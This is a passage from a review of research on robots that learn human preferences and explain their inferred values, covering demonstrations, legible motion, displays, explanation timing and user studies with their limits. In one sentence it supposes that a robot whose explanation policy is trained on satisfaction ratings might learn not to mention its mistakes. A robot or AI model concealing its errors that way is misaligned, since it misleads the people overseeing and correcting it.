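Suppose the coffee robot's laptop weight is 0.5, and the observer thinks 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely. On one table, these weights would make the robot carry the cup past the laptop at distances of 10, 12, 30 and 33 centimetres. If the robot assumes she judges distance exactly, it calculates that seeing the cup pass at 10 centimetres makes her certain of the weight, so it stops. But a real person can't tell 10 centimetres from 12, so she has ruled out only the weights of 2 and 4 and is 50% sure. The robot should have shown her a second table, on which weights of 0.5 and 1 lead to visibly different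 paths.

The exact model made this mistake in the driving simulator. It found a situation in which every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path, so it showed only that example.

Huang and colleagues therefore tried models of a less strict observer. In some, she rules out a set of weights only if the behaviour it would produce differs from what she saw by more than a threshold. In others, she rules nothing out, but considers a set of weights less likely the more that behaviour differs. The researchers measured the difference by the reward lost, by the physical distance between the two paths, or by strategy, which treats all merges in front of the other car as the same.

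In an online test of the chosen examples, 161 people watched the car and then predicted which of four paths it would take in each of six new situations. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong.

People did best after seeing examples from the model with a threshold on physical distance. They scored significantly higher than people who saw the exact model's single example, but not significantly higher than people who saw eight examples from random situations. Most of the forgiving models did little better than the exact one, and Huang and colleagues picked out the best model after seeing the scores, which makes its advantage look more reliable than it is.

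The number of examples made almost no difference, but their variety did. People who had seen the car use only one strategy, such as merging in front, did worse on tests of the opposite strategy than people who had seen neither strategy. They seem to have concluded that the car always behaved the same way. Similarly, a coffee robot that shows one detour around the laptop may lead its teacher to think it will always take the detour, even when that means tilting the cup. When Huang and colleagues made the algorithm add examples until it had covered every strategy, its students did narrowly beat the random group.

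### Starting from what the person expects

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) proposes choosing demonstrations based on what the person would otherwise predict. In its example, a delivery robot's penalty for crossing a patch of mud equals that of three ordinary steps. The robot first takes a two-step detour around some mud. The person learns that the robot prefers to avoid mud but not how strongly, so she may now expect it to avoid mud however long the detour.

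The robot next chooses a map on which the detour would take four extra steps, and drives through the mud. She expected it to take the detour, so she learns that it treats mud as less bad than four extra steps. She now knows that mud is equivalent to between two and four steps. Detours on a grid always add an even number of steps, so for a single patch of mud this range is enough to predict what the robot will do.

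Standard methods could miss the value of the second demonstration because they compare the robot's path with versions that change one action and then continue as the robot would. One version first steps around the mud and later drives through it, which no set of weights in this task would produce and no person would expect. Lee and colleagues instead sample sets of weights that the person might currently believe and work out the path each would lead her to predict. The robot shows the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining weights, updates its model of her belief, and repeats.

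They recruited 216 people online to learn how robots behaved in three grid tasks and then draw the robots' paths on new maps. A comparison group got demonstrations from a method that used the one-action changes. Both groups saw uncluttered maps that changed little from one demonstration to the next, because *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) had found that this helped people.

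On the hardest maps, people whose demonstrations took their expectations into account drew the best path 44% of the time, compared with 37% for the others. They did worse on the easiest maps (83% compared with 90%), and the overall difference was not significant. This group also reported more mental effort, watched the demonstrations more often and took longer on each test.

In theory, both sets of demonstrations narrowed down the weights equally by the end, so the difference must have come from how people processed them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too surprising. A demonstration that contradicts someone's expectations gives her the most to learn, but she also has to work out why she was wrong.

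The robot can check what the user has understood before moving on. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, added tests between the demonstrations. After each short lesson, the user predicts the robot's path on a new map. If she gets it wrong, the robot shows the correct path, gives another demonstration aimed at her mistake, and keeps testing her until she gets it right. The robot also uses her wrong answers to improve its model of her. For example, if she sends the robot through mud that it would avoid, she must be underestimating the robot's penalty for mud.

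In a study with 204 participants, Lee scored predictions by regret, the reward that a person's predicted path loses compared with the robot's own. Average regret was 0.42 for people who only watched demonstrations and 0.24, or 43% lower, for people who got the full sequence of tests and corrections. Both groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests combined, so the second group didn't do better simply by having more of them. Most of the gain came from the harder of two tasks, in which the robot could detour to collect a skateboard.

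### Demonstrations compared with numbers

This teaching takes much longer than showing someone the weights. Lee compared the two in a second study with another 204 people. One group saw the weights as a bar chart with numbers, which stayed on screen during the final test. Another got the demonstrations, tests and corrections, and a third got both.

| | Weights only | Demonstrations and tests | Both |
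|---|---|---|---|
| Regret in the delivery task | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Regret in the skateboard task | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 5) | 4.21 | 3.65 | 4.19 |
| Ease of learning (out of 5) | 3.76 | 3.25 | 3.22 |

People who saw only the weights found learning easiest and rated their own understanding highest on average, but they made the worst predictions. The skateboard task shows how this can happen. The robot gets a penalty of 1 for each step on foot and 0.175 for each step on the skateboard. Walking 8 steps straight to the goal gives a total penalty of 8, while walking 4 steps to the skateboard and riding 8 more gives 5.4. A person can read both weights correctly and still draw the direct route because she hasn't added up the penalties for the skateboard route.

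However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The groups with demonstrations also practised the kind of prediction the final test required and got corrections, while the weights-only group went straight from the chart to the test. Lee would have needed another group that had the weights and the practice but no demonstrations.

Sanneman and Shah found that direct information worked best, but they compared it with demonstrations from a simpler method, which shows the moments when the choice between the robot's best and worst actions matters most.

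Demonstrations are a poor way to convey the weights themselves. In Lee's first study, participants guessed the weights at the end of each task. Even with the full sequence of tests and corrections, 28 of 68 people got the signs wrong in the easier delivery task, mistaking something the robot avoided for something it sought, or the reverse. When people were also given the numerical weights, their predictions were at least as good as with demonstrations alone, and they felt that they understood more.

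A robot that is still learning can sometimes show its estimate without a separate lesson. In one condition, Merker and colleagues had their robot arm carry out the task with its current weights before asking for help. Other robots learn by showing a person several behaviours and asking which she prefers, so their questions could also reveal what they have learned. But *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that the questions that teach a robot the most may look arbitrary or misleading to a person. Yuan and colleagues had a similar worry when they made the scouts propose their best plans.

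### Motion that reveals the goal

In shared autonomy, the person watches the robot while she steers it, so its movement can show her what it has inferred. Suppose she is steering a robot arm towards a tissue near a cup. The robot has correctly inferred that she wants the tissue, but the shortest path to the tissue looks just like the path to the cup. She can't tell whether the robot has identified her goal, so she keeps steering.

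Roboticists call movement legible if an observer can quickly tell from it where the robot is going. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, gave each possible movement a legibility score:

legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most plausible other goal)

The probabilities come from a model of how a person would steer towards each goal. The robot then picks the movement with the highest value of λ · legibility + progress, where progress increases as the movement brings the arm closer to the goal. The constant λ sets how far the robot will stray from the shortest path to make its guess clear.

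Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model gives the direct movement a probability of 0.30 if the person wants the tissue and 0.28 if she wants the cup. The movement's legibility is log(0.30/0.28), or 0.07. A movement that swings out to the far side of the tissue has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, so its legibility is 0.69. Suppose also that the progress scores are −10.0 for the direct movement and −10.4 for the swing. When λ is 0, the robot goes straight. When λ is 1, adding legibility to progress gives totals of −9.93 and −9.71, so the robot swings out.

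The robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal. The user's share of the steering can fall from 60% to 20%, and if she lets go of the joystick, the robot finishes the movement alone.

Liu and colleagues tested three values of λ on 20 people, who steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. Each person did 15 trials. Halfway through each trial, the program paused so that the person could say whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. People rated the robot's behaviour in separate trials.

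| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Trials in which people identified the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive the behaviour was (out of 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How well they collaborated (out of 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people identified the target hardly more often than by guessing. The medium legibility setting almost solved this problem, so the strongest had little left to improve. Some participants disliked the strongest setting because the robot seemed too assertive, though they found its movements clear. Legibility also reduced how hard people pushed the joystick, but again the two stronger settings did not differ significantly.

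In a second study, 15 people steered a real robot arm towards one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27% and made the task take 12% longer, or about 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. That seems a good trade for someone who finds a joystick tiring, but less so for someone in a hurry. (Joystick effort is physical, so the saving doesn't show that people had less to think about.)

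Both studies tested legible motion in an easy case, with two targets in nearly the same direction from the starting point. On a crowded table, swinging away from one object may bring the arm closer to a third. Liu and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should help the user notice the mistake sooner, but she would then have to correct a robot that had taken over most of the steering.

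These robots showed which object they thought a person wanted, and Liu and colleagues' method may not work for showing weights. A robot can exaggerate its path to the tissue because the path is only a way of getting there, but someone trying to learn a robot's weights uses the path itself as evidence. If the coffee robot swung far out to show that it took the laptop into account, its teacher would reasonably conclude that it gave the laptop more weight than it did. Huang and colleagues' car avoided this problem because it drove exactly as its weights required, and the algorithm chose only the traffic around it.

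### Boxes on a screen and spoken guesses

A screen or a voice can show the robot's estimate without changing its path. Researchers had usually tested such displays together with a particular control method, which made it hard to tell whether the display or the controller had helped. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the controller the same and changed only what people saw or heard.

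Twenty-five people used a game controller to steer a robot arm, which helped them reach the object it estimated they wanted. In the simpler task, they put bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the harder one, they picked three items from a cluttered group of six and put each in the right recycling bin. Everyone tried the assistance with four kinds of feedback, the assistance without feedback, and steering without assistance, then chose a favourite for each task.

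| Version | What the person saw or heard | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse visual | A box around the robot's best guess | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes around all candidates, with names, confidence scores and colours | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse spoken | The name of the best guess, whenever it changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | The name and confidence score of each object above 40% | 0% | 8% |
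| No feedback | Nothing, but the robot still helped | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | Nothing | 4% | 8% |

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched what the person wanted and made the guess change less often. The robot used the same inference method throughout, so the feedback must have changed how people steered. Someone who sees a box appear around the wrong bottle can push the joystick the other way before the arm has moved far.

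Belsare and colleagues found no significant differences between the four kinds of feedback on either measure. Showing the robot's full belief, with a confidence score for every object, didn't measurably help people more than showing its best guess. With 25 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit. The rich spoken version also revealed less than its name suggests, because at most two objects can have a confidence score above 40%.

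People's preferences differed more between the two tasks. For shelving, 13 people liked the rich visual display best and 6 the sparse one. For sorting, 4 liked the rich display best and 12 the sparse one. One participant enjoyed seeing the robot's confidence scores during shelving, but in the sorting task "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Belsare and colleagues think the cluttered scene left people less able to deal with the extra information.

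People in the sorting task already knew which object they wanted, so one box was enough for them to check whether the robot had guessed it. Users in the spacecraft study needed help deciding what was wrong, and more advanced explanations helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain. This difference between the tasks would explain the apparent conflict between the results.

People said visual feedback helped them understand the robot's plan more than speech did and made them trust the robot more. They could glance at a screen when they chose but had to listen to speech as it came, and the robot sometimes changed its guess quickly. Some still preferred brief spoken updates, which let them keep their eyes on the arm. Compared with assistance alone, only the sparse visual display significantly raised trust, and only in the sorting task, where the average rating rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

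The case for screens may be weaker when a robot has weights to show, because a box can mark the bottle the robot has guessed but not a value such as "saving time". A robot that learns from occasional corrections also changes its weights less often than one that revises its guess with every push of a joystick, so speech would interrupt the user less. Belsare and colleagues tested neither possibility.

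### Headsets and wristbands

Users can miss information on a screen when they are looking elsewhere. To address this, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, combined an augmented-reality headset with a haptic wristband. The headset drew the robot's possible paths over the real scene, showing likely paths in bright orange and fading unlikely ones until they were invisible. The wristband squeezed the wearer's wrist when the robot needed guidance, and vibrated to show which way to steer. For instance, alternating vibrations above and below the wrist meant that the robot needed guidance on whether to go up or down.

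Ten people taught a robot arm tasks such as where to put a cup while playing a game on a screen, and they couldn't watch both at once. They scored higher in the game when they wore the wristband, with or without the headset, because they could ignore the robot until the wristband alerted them. With both devices, they spent less time steering the arm and taught it more per second than with either device alone or with a display on the game's screen. The headset showed them when the robot had learned the task, so they could stop.

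Mullen and colleagues' robot also inferred goals, choosing from a short list it had in advance. The wristband could probably work as well for a robot that learns weights, since its signal to look at the robot now means the same in both cases. The headset would be harder to adapt, because each path it drew would reflect all the weights at once.

Several participants found the headset uncomfortable, and on its own it did no better than the ordinary screen. Mullen and colleagues therefore suggest combining the wristband with a screen that the user can see while working with the robot.

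## When the robot should explain, and how it can adapt to the user

Mullen and colleagues' wristband squeezed only when the robot needed guidance. Other robots that explain themselves also have to decide when to do so. The coffee robot could mention the laptop before or after reaching it. It could speak unprompted or only when asked. It could list all its weights at the start or mention each one when it matters, and it could speak once a day or every few seconds.

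### Before or after the action

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared early and late explanations in a driving simulator. The car drove itself, and three times per drive it did something unexpected, such as stopping for a police vehicle. Each of the 32 participants took four drives: one with no explanations, one where the car explained each action seven seconds beforehand, one where it explained within a second afterwards, and one where it asked for permission first.

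People rated their trust in the car significantly higher when it explained itself beforehand than in any of the other drives. Average trust across the drives with early and late explanations was not significantly higher than without explanations, so the late ones seem to have done little to increase trust. People ranked the car that asked for permission about as trustworthy as the one that explained itself beforehand, but they rated it as less intelligent.

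Workload on the NASA-TLX didn't differ significantly between the drives. It averaged only 3.5 out of 20, which isn't surprising for passengers in a self-driving car, so explanations could have reduced it only slightly. The comparison of trust is also somewhat confounded because each type of drive had different events. The drive with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, which may have alarmed people regardless of what the car said.

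Still, the result fits the earlier driving experiments that Du and colleagues summarise. In three of them, the car explained itself before acting, and the benefits included higher trust or less anxiety. In a fourth, the car asked the driver to take over and explained why only afterwards, and trust didn't rise significantly. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes another experiment, by Haspiel and colleagues, in which explanations came seven seconds before, one second before or seven seconds after an action. Earlier explanations led to better understanding.

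A robot can explain a failure in advance only if it can predict it. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) gave a Fetch robot assumptions to check as it worked, for example that a screw was still where its camera had located it. If an assumption failed, the proactive robot explained the problem before trying a step that would probably fail. A reactive version had no such checks and explained failures only after they happened. In an online study, 186 people watched three videos of the robot failing to add a screw to a kit of parts, one for each version in the table.

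| | Bare message | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot explained | Only that it had failed | Which step had failed | What was wrong, and what it therefore couldn't do |
| Viewers who identified an empty screw bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Viewers who identified a moved screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Viewers who identified an out-of-reach kit | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Trust (out of 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
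| "Explained at an appropriate time" (out of 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |

The proactive robot did best on every measure, but it also gave better information. It named the cause, while the reactive robot could name only the step that had failed, so viewers of the reactive version had less information when they picked a cause from a list. Even the timing ratings depended on more than timing, since people rated the timing of the reactive messages significantly better than that of the bare ones, though the robot gave both at the same point. To isolate timing, the researchers would have needed a robot that named the cause only after failing.

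Telling users in advance about a robot's abilities and limits doesn't always raise trust. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), 120 people ordered food from a robot waiter. Some heard beforehand what the waiter could do and that it might misunderstand them. They enjoyed the conversation more than people whose waiter only apologised for its mistakes, and were more willing to use the robot again. But they didn't find it easier to use or trust its performance significantly more.

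### On request or unprompted

Asking a robot for an explanation is itself work, as Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*. The user has to realise what she needs to know, put it into words, ask, watch for the answer and take it in. An unprompted explanation requires only the last two steps, so a robot that waits for questions can require more effort from the user, even though it would seem to interrupt her least.

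In one study, 60 people marked victims and damage on a map while a robot, secretly controlled by a researcher, searched a collapsed building in the game Minecraft. The robot left its planned route when debris blocked the way or it found a new opening in a wall. Depending on the group, it explained these changes automatically, only on request, or never. In pilot tests, most people didn't ask for explanations, so the researchers added a fourth group that practised asking the robot a question during training.

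This practice led to more communication than automatic explanations did, but it didn't help people find more victims. People with automatic explanations drew more accurate maps than those who had practised asking, but this is weak evidence for automatic explanations. Accuracy didn't differ significantly across the four groups overall, and people who got no explanations did about as well.

The reluctance to ask may be a bigger problem for value estimates, because a teacher who doesn't suspect that the robot has misjudged the laptop has no reason to ask about it.

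A robot that speaks unprompted has to predict when someone wants an explanation. To study this, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* showed 186 participants 16 videos of situations ranging from successful interactions to robot errors. Wachowiak's *When, What, and How to Explain?* lists errors, inabilities and uncertain decisions among the situations in which people want an explanation.

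Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found that surprise was a good guide to when a robot should explain itself. They surveyed 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. For example, a user wants the robot to put cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door while holding cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that someone wanted an explanation by 3.3.

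People found explanations most useful when they gave the circumstances behind the action, such as the closed door. These scored 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for a long list of the robot's beliefs and 1.6 for its overall goal. The low score for goals is a warning for robots that explain plans by a person's values. "Because you care about the laptop" may not help much unless the robot adds that the direct path passes close to it. (The users in the survey had set the goal themselves, though, so hearing it again gave them no new information. A weight that the robot has inferred could be news.)

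Wang and colleagues' method predicts surprise by keeping a list, for each action, of the actions the user expects next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it to the list, so it explains each unusual sequence only once. Each user can have their own list. The researchers built the method into a simulated household robot but haven't tested it with people.

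The method could miss changes in a value estimate. Suppose a robot once went around the laptop to avoid a cable and now does so because it has learned that the laptop matters. The movement is already on the list, so the robot wouldn't explain the new reason.

### All at once or in pieces

Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed splitting a long explanation and giving each part during the task, when the plan calls for it. They built on Chakraborti and colleagues' method of correcting a person's model of the task. The new method works like this:

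1. The robot uses the person's model to work out what plan she expects.
2. It finds the first action where its own plan differs.
3. It finds the smallest set of corrections that makes the two plans agree up to and including that action, and explains them just before acting.
4. It adds the corrections to its picture of what she knows, and repeats the process until she would expect the rest of the plan.

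A Mars rover might explain that its camera needs calibrating just before it calibrates it, and wait to mention its limited storage space until it has to drop a sample. But a later correction can make an earlier action look wrong. In the strictest version of this method, the robot prevents this by checking the whole plan so far. In a looser version, it checks only the next action, on the assumption that busy people don't look back. In another, it allows that several plans may be equally good and explains an action only if it fits none of the plans the person could reasonably expect, which usually leaves less to explain.

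In the user study, 150 people supervised a simulated rover online and judged whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. The researchers had inserted two random actions that people should have questioned. Participants also had to solve three spatial puzzles, which made the task more demanding.

| | Pieces at evenly spread times | Whole explanation | Pieces when needed (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
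| Correct judgements | 75% | 80% | 85–87% |
| Actions questioned | 8.8 | 7.3 | 4.9–5.3 |

People who got each piece of the explanation when they needed it also reported significantly lower workload on the NASA-TLX. The three versions didn't differ significantly. Splitting the explanation without regard to the plan made people less accurate than giving it whole, so the benefit must have come from matching each piece to an action.

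Some of that benefit may have come from the timing of the corrections. A correction just before an odd action suggests that the action is intentional, so a supervisor could approve it without understanding why the correction mattered. The researchers also analysed only the 94 people who had spotted both random actions. They excluded similar numbers from each group (10 to 12 people), so the exclusions probably didn't favour one method, but the results describe only people who could do the task fairly well.

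A list of weights is harder to split up than a list of facts about a rover, because each weight is meaningful only relative to the others. A robot could instead explain one trade-off at a time, such as prioritizing distance from the laptop over speed.

### How often

Well-timed messages can still come too often. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-legged guide robot that led 12 people along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. The robot used a language model to produce short spoken messages, for example that a chair was on the left and the path ahead was clear.

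In one condition, the robot described only obstacles, every three seconds. In another, it also used its planned route, at the same rate. In a third, it used both but gave a message every two seconds. When the robot used both kinds of information, people were significantly more satisfied with messages every three seconds (an average rating of 3.74 out of 5) than every two (3.26). Average trust was also higher, at 3.81 compared with 3.49, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.063).

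Even the slower robot sent a message every three seconds, which is fast. The researchers limited messages to about eight words, so it could say up to 160 words a minute. The faster robot sent a message every two seconds, or up to 240 words a minute, so it could have been talking almost without a break. It also drew on four camera images per message instead of one, so its messages may have differed in content as well as frequency.

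The two blind or visually impaired participants didn't report the overload that sighted participants experienced, and they liked hearing about an obstacle more than once. Two people are too few to show what blind users prefer, but explanations frequent enough to annoy sighted volunteers may suit the people the robot is meant for.

### Reading the user

If people differ this much, a robot could adapt its explanations to each person. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) compared an adaptive robot with fixed ones. Each of the 72 participants worked with a virtual robot to rescue victims in a set order within ten minutes. One fixed robot spoke only when it needed help, another reported what it was doing, and a third also gave its reasons. The adaptive robot gave a reason once and then left it out, much as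 the scouts shortened messages they had already sent. When less than five minutes remained, it sent only the most important messages.

People trusted the communicative robots more than the mostly silent one and found them easier to understand. But Verhagen and colleagues found no evidence that communicating more or adding reasons raised workload, so there was no clear extra workload for the adaptive robot to reduce. When the person and robot depended heavily on each other, only the robot that always gave reasons improved situation awareness compared with the mostly silent one. Leaving out repeated reasons may therefore have reduced people's situation awareness, although the study had only about 18 people per robot and may have been too small to detect a benefit from the adaptive robot.

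This robot adapted to the time and to what it had already said, but it couldn't tell whether the person was struggling. Wachowiak is exploring whether eye gaze can show that someone is confused and what is confusing them. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would estimate workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements. It would give short summaries when workload is high, explain early and calmly when stress is high, and switch to visual or interactive explanations when the user loses interest.

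Fernando and colleagues have proposed their system but haven't tested it. One difficulty is that a rescuer's heart may be racing because of the fire rather than the robot. Their rules can also conflict. They recommend giving reasons when people find an AI system hard to predict and being brief when people are overloaded, but a robot that does something strange in an emergency may cause both problems at once.

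Familiarity with robots is easier to measure, because the robot can ask about it. In Reimann and colleagues' restaurant study, people with more experience of robots gave higher ratings to a robot waiter that explained misunderstandings as they occurred. Ratings of the waiter that explained its abilities in advance also rose with experience, but fell sharply among people who called themselves extremely familiar with robots. Only three people were in that group, so the drop may be due to chance.

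*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) suggests that a robot delay its explanations when the user is busy with something important. It also proposes treating an explanation as one of the actions a robot can take, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can decide when to give one. The paper doesn't test either idea. The algorithm's decisions would depend heavily on what it learns from. If it learned from satisfaction ratings, for example, the robot might learn not to mention a mistake.

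Future tests will also have to separate the effect of adapting to the user from the effect of saying less. An adaptive robot often says less, and a fixed robot that said less might do as well. Researchers could check this by giving each person in a comparison group the sequence of long and short messages that the adaptive robot had chosen for someone else.

### When a changed weight is worth mentioning

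None of these experiments tested when a robot should report changes in its value estimate, so any rule about timing is an inference. Since surprise makes people want explanations and early explanations work better, a reasonable rule is for the robot to explain the change when a new weight alters its plan, before it carries out the new plan.

In the earlier two-path example, the coffee robot takes the direct path when the laptop's weight is below 1 and the detour when it is above 1. Suppose the robot last reported a weight of 0.5, and the teacher's corrections have since raised it to 0.9. The robot would still take the direct path, so it says nothing. Another correction raises the weight to 1.1, and the detour now scores better than the direct path, 4.77 to 4.72. Before setting off, the robot explains that it will go around the laptop because it now thinks the laptop matters more to the teacher.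 If it had spoken only after large changes, it might have reported the increase to 0.9, which didn't affect the plan, and missed the increase to 1.1.

The robot should compare its plan with the one that the last *reported* weights would produce. Suppose the weight is still 0.9 the next day, but someone has moved the laptop, so the robot now takes the detour at any weight above 0.7. A robot that only looked for new changes in the weight would stay silent, but the teacher last heard 0.5 and would expect the direct path.

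The robot could also consider how much better the new plan is. At a weight of 1.1, the detour is better by only 0.05, while at a weight of 2 it is better by 0.5. If the teacher is busy, the robot could explain the change only in the second case. A measure of workload would be useful here, if the robot could read one reliably.

Changes the teacher didn't intend deserve more attention than those she intended. If she pushes the arm away from the laptop, she probably expects the robot to give the laptop more weight. She may not realise that an accidental tilt in the same push also changed another weight.

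This rule alone wouldn't have helped the teacher in the original coffee case, because the robot had underestimated the laptop's weight from the start and had no change to report. The robot would also need to report its initial estimate, or speak up when its choice between two plans depends on a weight it is unsure of. The second option would require it to track its uncertainty.

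## Whether explanations help people teach the robot better

The scout game gave little support to the idea that users can correct a robot faster when they know what it believes. The scouts learned about as well from players given brief explanations as from players given full ones. But those players could only accept or reject a path, while someone who can guide a robot's arm has more ways to act on what she learns.

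In the coffee case, the teacher already knows that the laptop matters, and she would probably show this if she realised that her demonstrations had left it unclear. She may not need to hear the robot's full estimate of her values. Merker and colleagues therefore designed a robot that works out which feature its teacher may have neglected, names it in one sentence and asks her to demonstrate again.

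### Finding the neglected feature

The robot looks at how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. A teacher who concentrates on keeping the cup level keeps it level every time, so levelness hardly varies. Her distance from the laptop varies widely if she doesn't care about it, but also if she cares and was busy with the cup. The robot's model of her demonstrations allows for both by giving every feature its own attention value β:

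P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(path) + β₂w₂φ₂(path) + … + βₙwₙφₙ(path))

More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help the robot tell a weight of zero from an attention value of zero, so it has to change what she attends to. The method has six steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about, such as the distance from a fork.
2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
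3. It compares this variation with that of simulated teachers, some of whom attended to the feature and some of whom ignored it.
4. It considers every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable one.
5. It tells the teacher that it is uncertain how to handle those features, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
6. It learns the weights from all the demonstrations together. It assumes that she attended mainly to the named features in the new ones and mainly to the other features in the old ones.

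The third step is necessary because a spread of 30 centimetres might be large for one feature and normal for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observed spread in laptop distance has a probability of 0.8 if the teacher neglected the laptop and 0.1 if she attended to it. The observed spread in levelness has a probability of 0.1 if she neglected it and 0.9 if she attended to it. The robot multiplies these to get 0.72 for neglecting only the laptop, 0.09 for neglecting nothing, 0.08 for neglecting both and 0.01 for neglecting only levelness. If it considered all four equally likely beforehand, it is now 80% sure that she neglected only the laptop. Each additional feature doubles the number of possible sets of neglected features, which is one reason to remove the irrelevant features first.

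The last step keeps the robot from misreading a teacher who lets the cup tilt because she is concentrating on the laptop. If the robot treated all her demonstrations alike, it would infer that she cares less about the cup than it had estimated.

In simulation, this method recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random. However, it can ask when there is little to gain. Simulated teachers who neglected the cup's height above the table happened to carry it at a good height anyway, so the robot did well before it asked.

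### What happened with real teachers

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. They told everyone to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot started with a fixed set of demonstrations and asked for three more in each of two tasks. Each person taught it under three conditions: after a request with no explanation, after watching the path it would currently take, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about.

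| | Bare request | Robot shows its current path | Robot names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the learned reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Same, if the robot treats all demonstrations alike | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.017 |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Time per demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the explanation improved the learned reward on average, and it did significantly better than the other two conditions. The improvement was small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best paths. It also depended entirely on the sixth step, since the three conditions gave almost the same result when the robot treated all demonstrations alike.

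The explanation therefore also helped the robot interpret what people did. After naming the laptop, the robot could reasonably assume that the next demonstrations were about the laptop, whereas after a bare request it would have had to guess. When the researchers gave it the same assumption in all three conditions, the explanation still did best, but the differences were no longer significant. The main comparison is a fair test of the complete method, but it doesn't establish that people gave better demonstrations.

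People who heard the robot's explanation taught it differently. Nearly all of them reported emphasising the feature it named, while people who had watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem. The explanation also led people to pay less attention to the features the robot hadn't named. When it asked about its distance from a person, its distance from the laptop varied more than three times as much between participants as it did after a request without an explanation.

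But the explanation didn't make clear what people should show the robot. Some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than they had before. Others kept as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. People who preferred watching the robot's path said, similarly, that it gave them something concrete to correct.

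The workload scores didn't differ significantly across the three conditions. People moved the same arm through the same task in each one, so knowing what to think about didn't reduce their physical effort. Their effort might fall if the robot needed fewer demonstrations, but everyone gave the same number.

The study also left out the problem that motivated the method, which is telling whether a teacher overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it. Everyone was told to care about all four goals, and the robot always named the right feature. A teacher who didn't care about the laptop would have had to give more demonstrations to make that clear. Merker and colleagues point out that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters. A yes-or-no answer takes a second or two, while three demonstrations took about 50 seconds.

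### Attaching the doubt to a question

Giving another round of demonstrations is more work for someone who has already struggled to show everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same three researchers had the robot show two paths and ask which one the person preferred.

The robot uses its diagnosis of the demonstrations to edit its estimate. It keeps what it learned about the features the teacher attended to, erases what it concluded about the ones she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when it looks for the most informative question, it tends to choose paths that differ in those features. It also uses the diagnosis to tell the teacher which feature to focus on when she compares the paths.

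Twelve people watched two coffee-carrying tasks on a screen and answered ten questions in each. Everyone tried both an edited and an unedited estimate, each with and without an explanation. The researchers had six hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| H1: Editing the estimate improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| H2: Explanations improve the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
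| H3: Explanations make questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| H4: Explanations make the purpose of questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| H5: Explanations help people express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
| H6: People prefer having explanations | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

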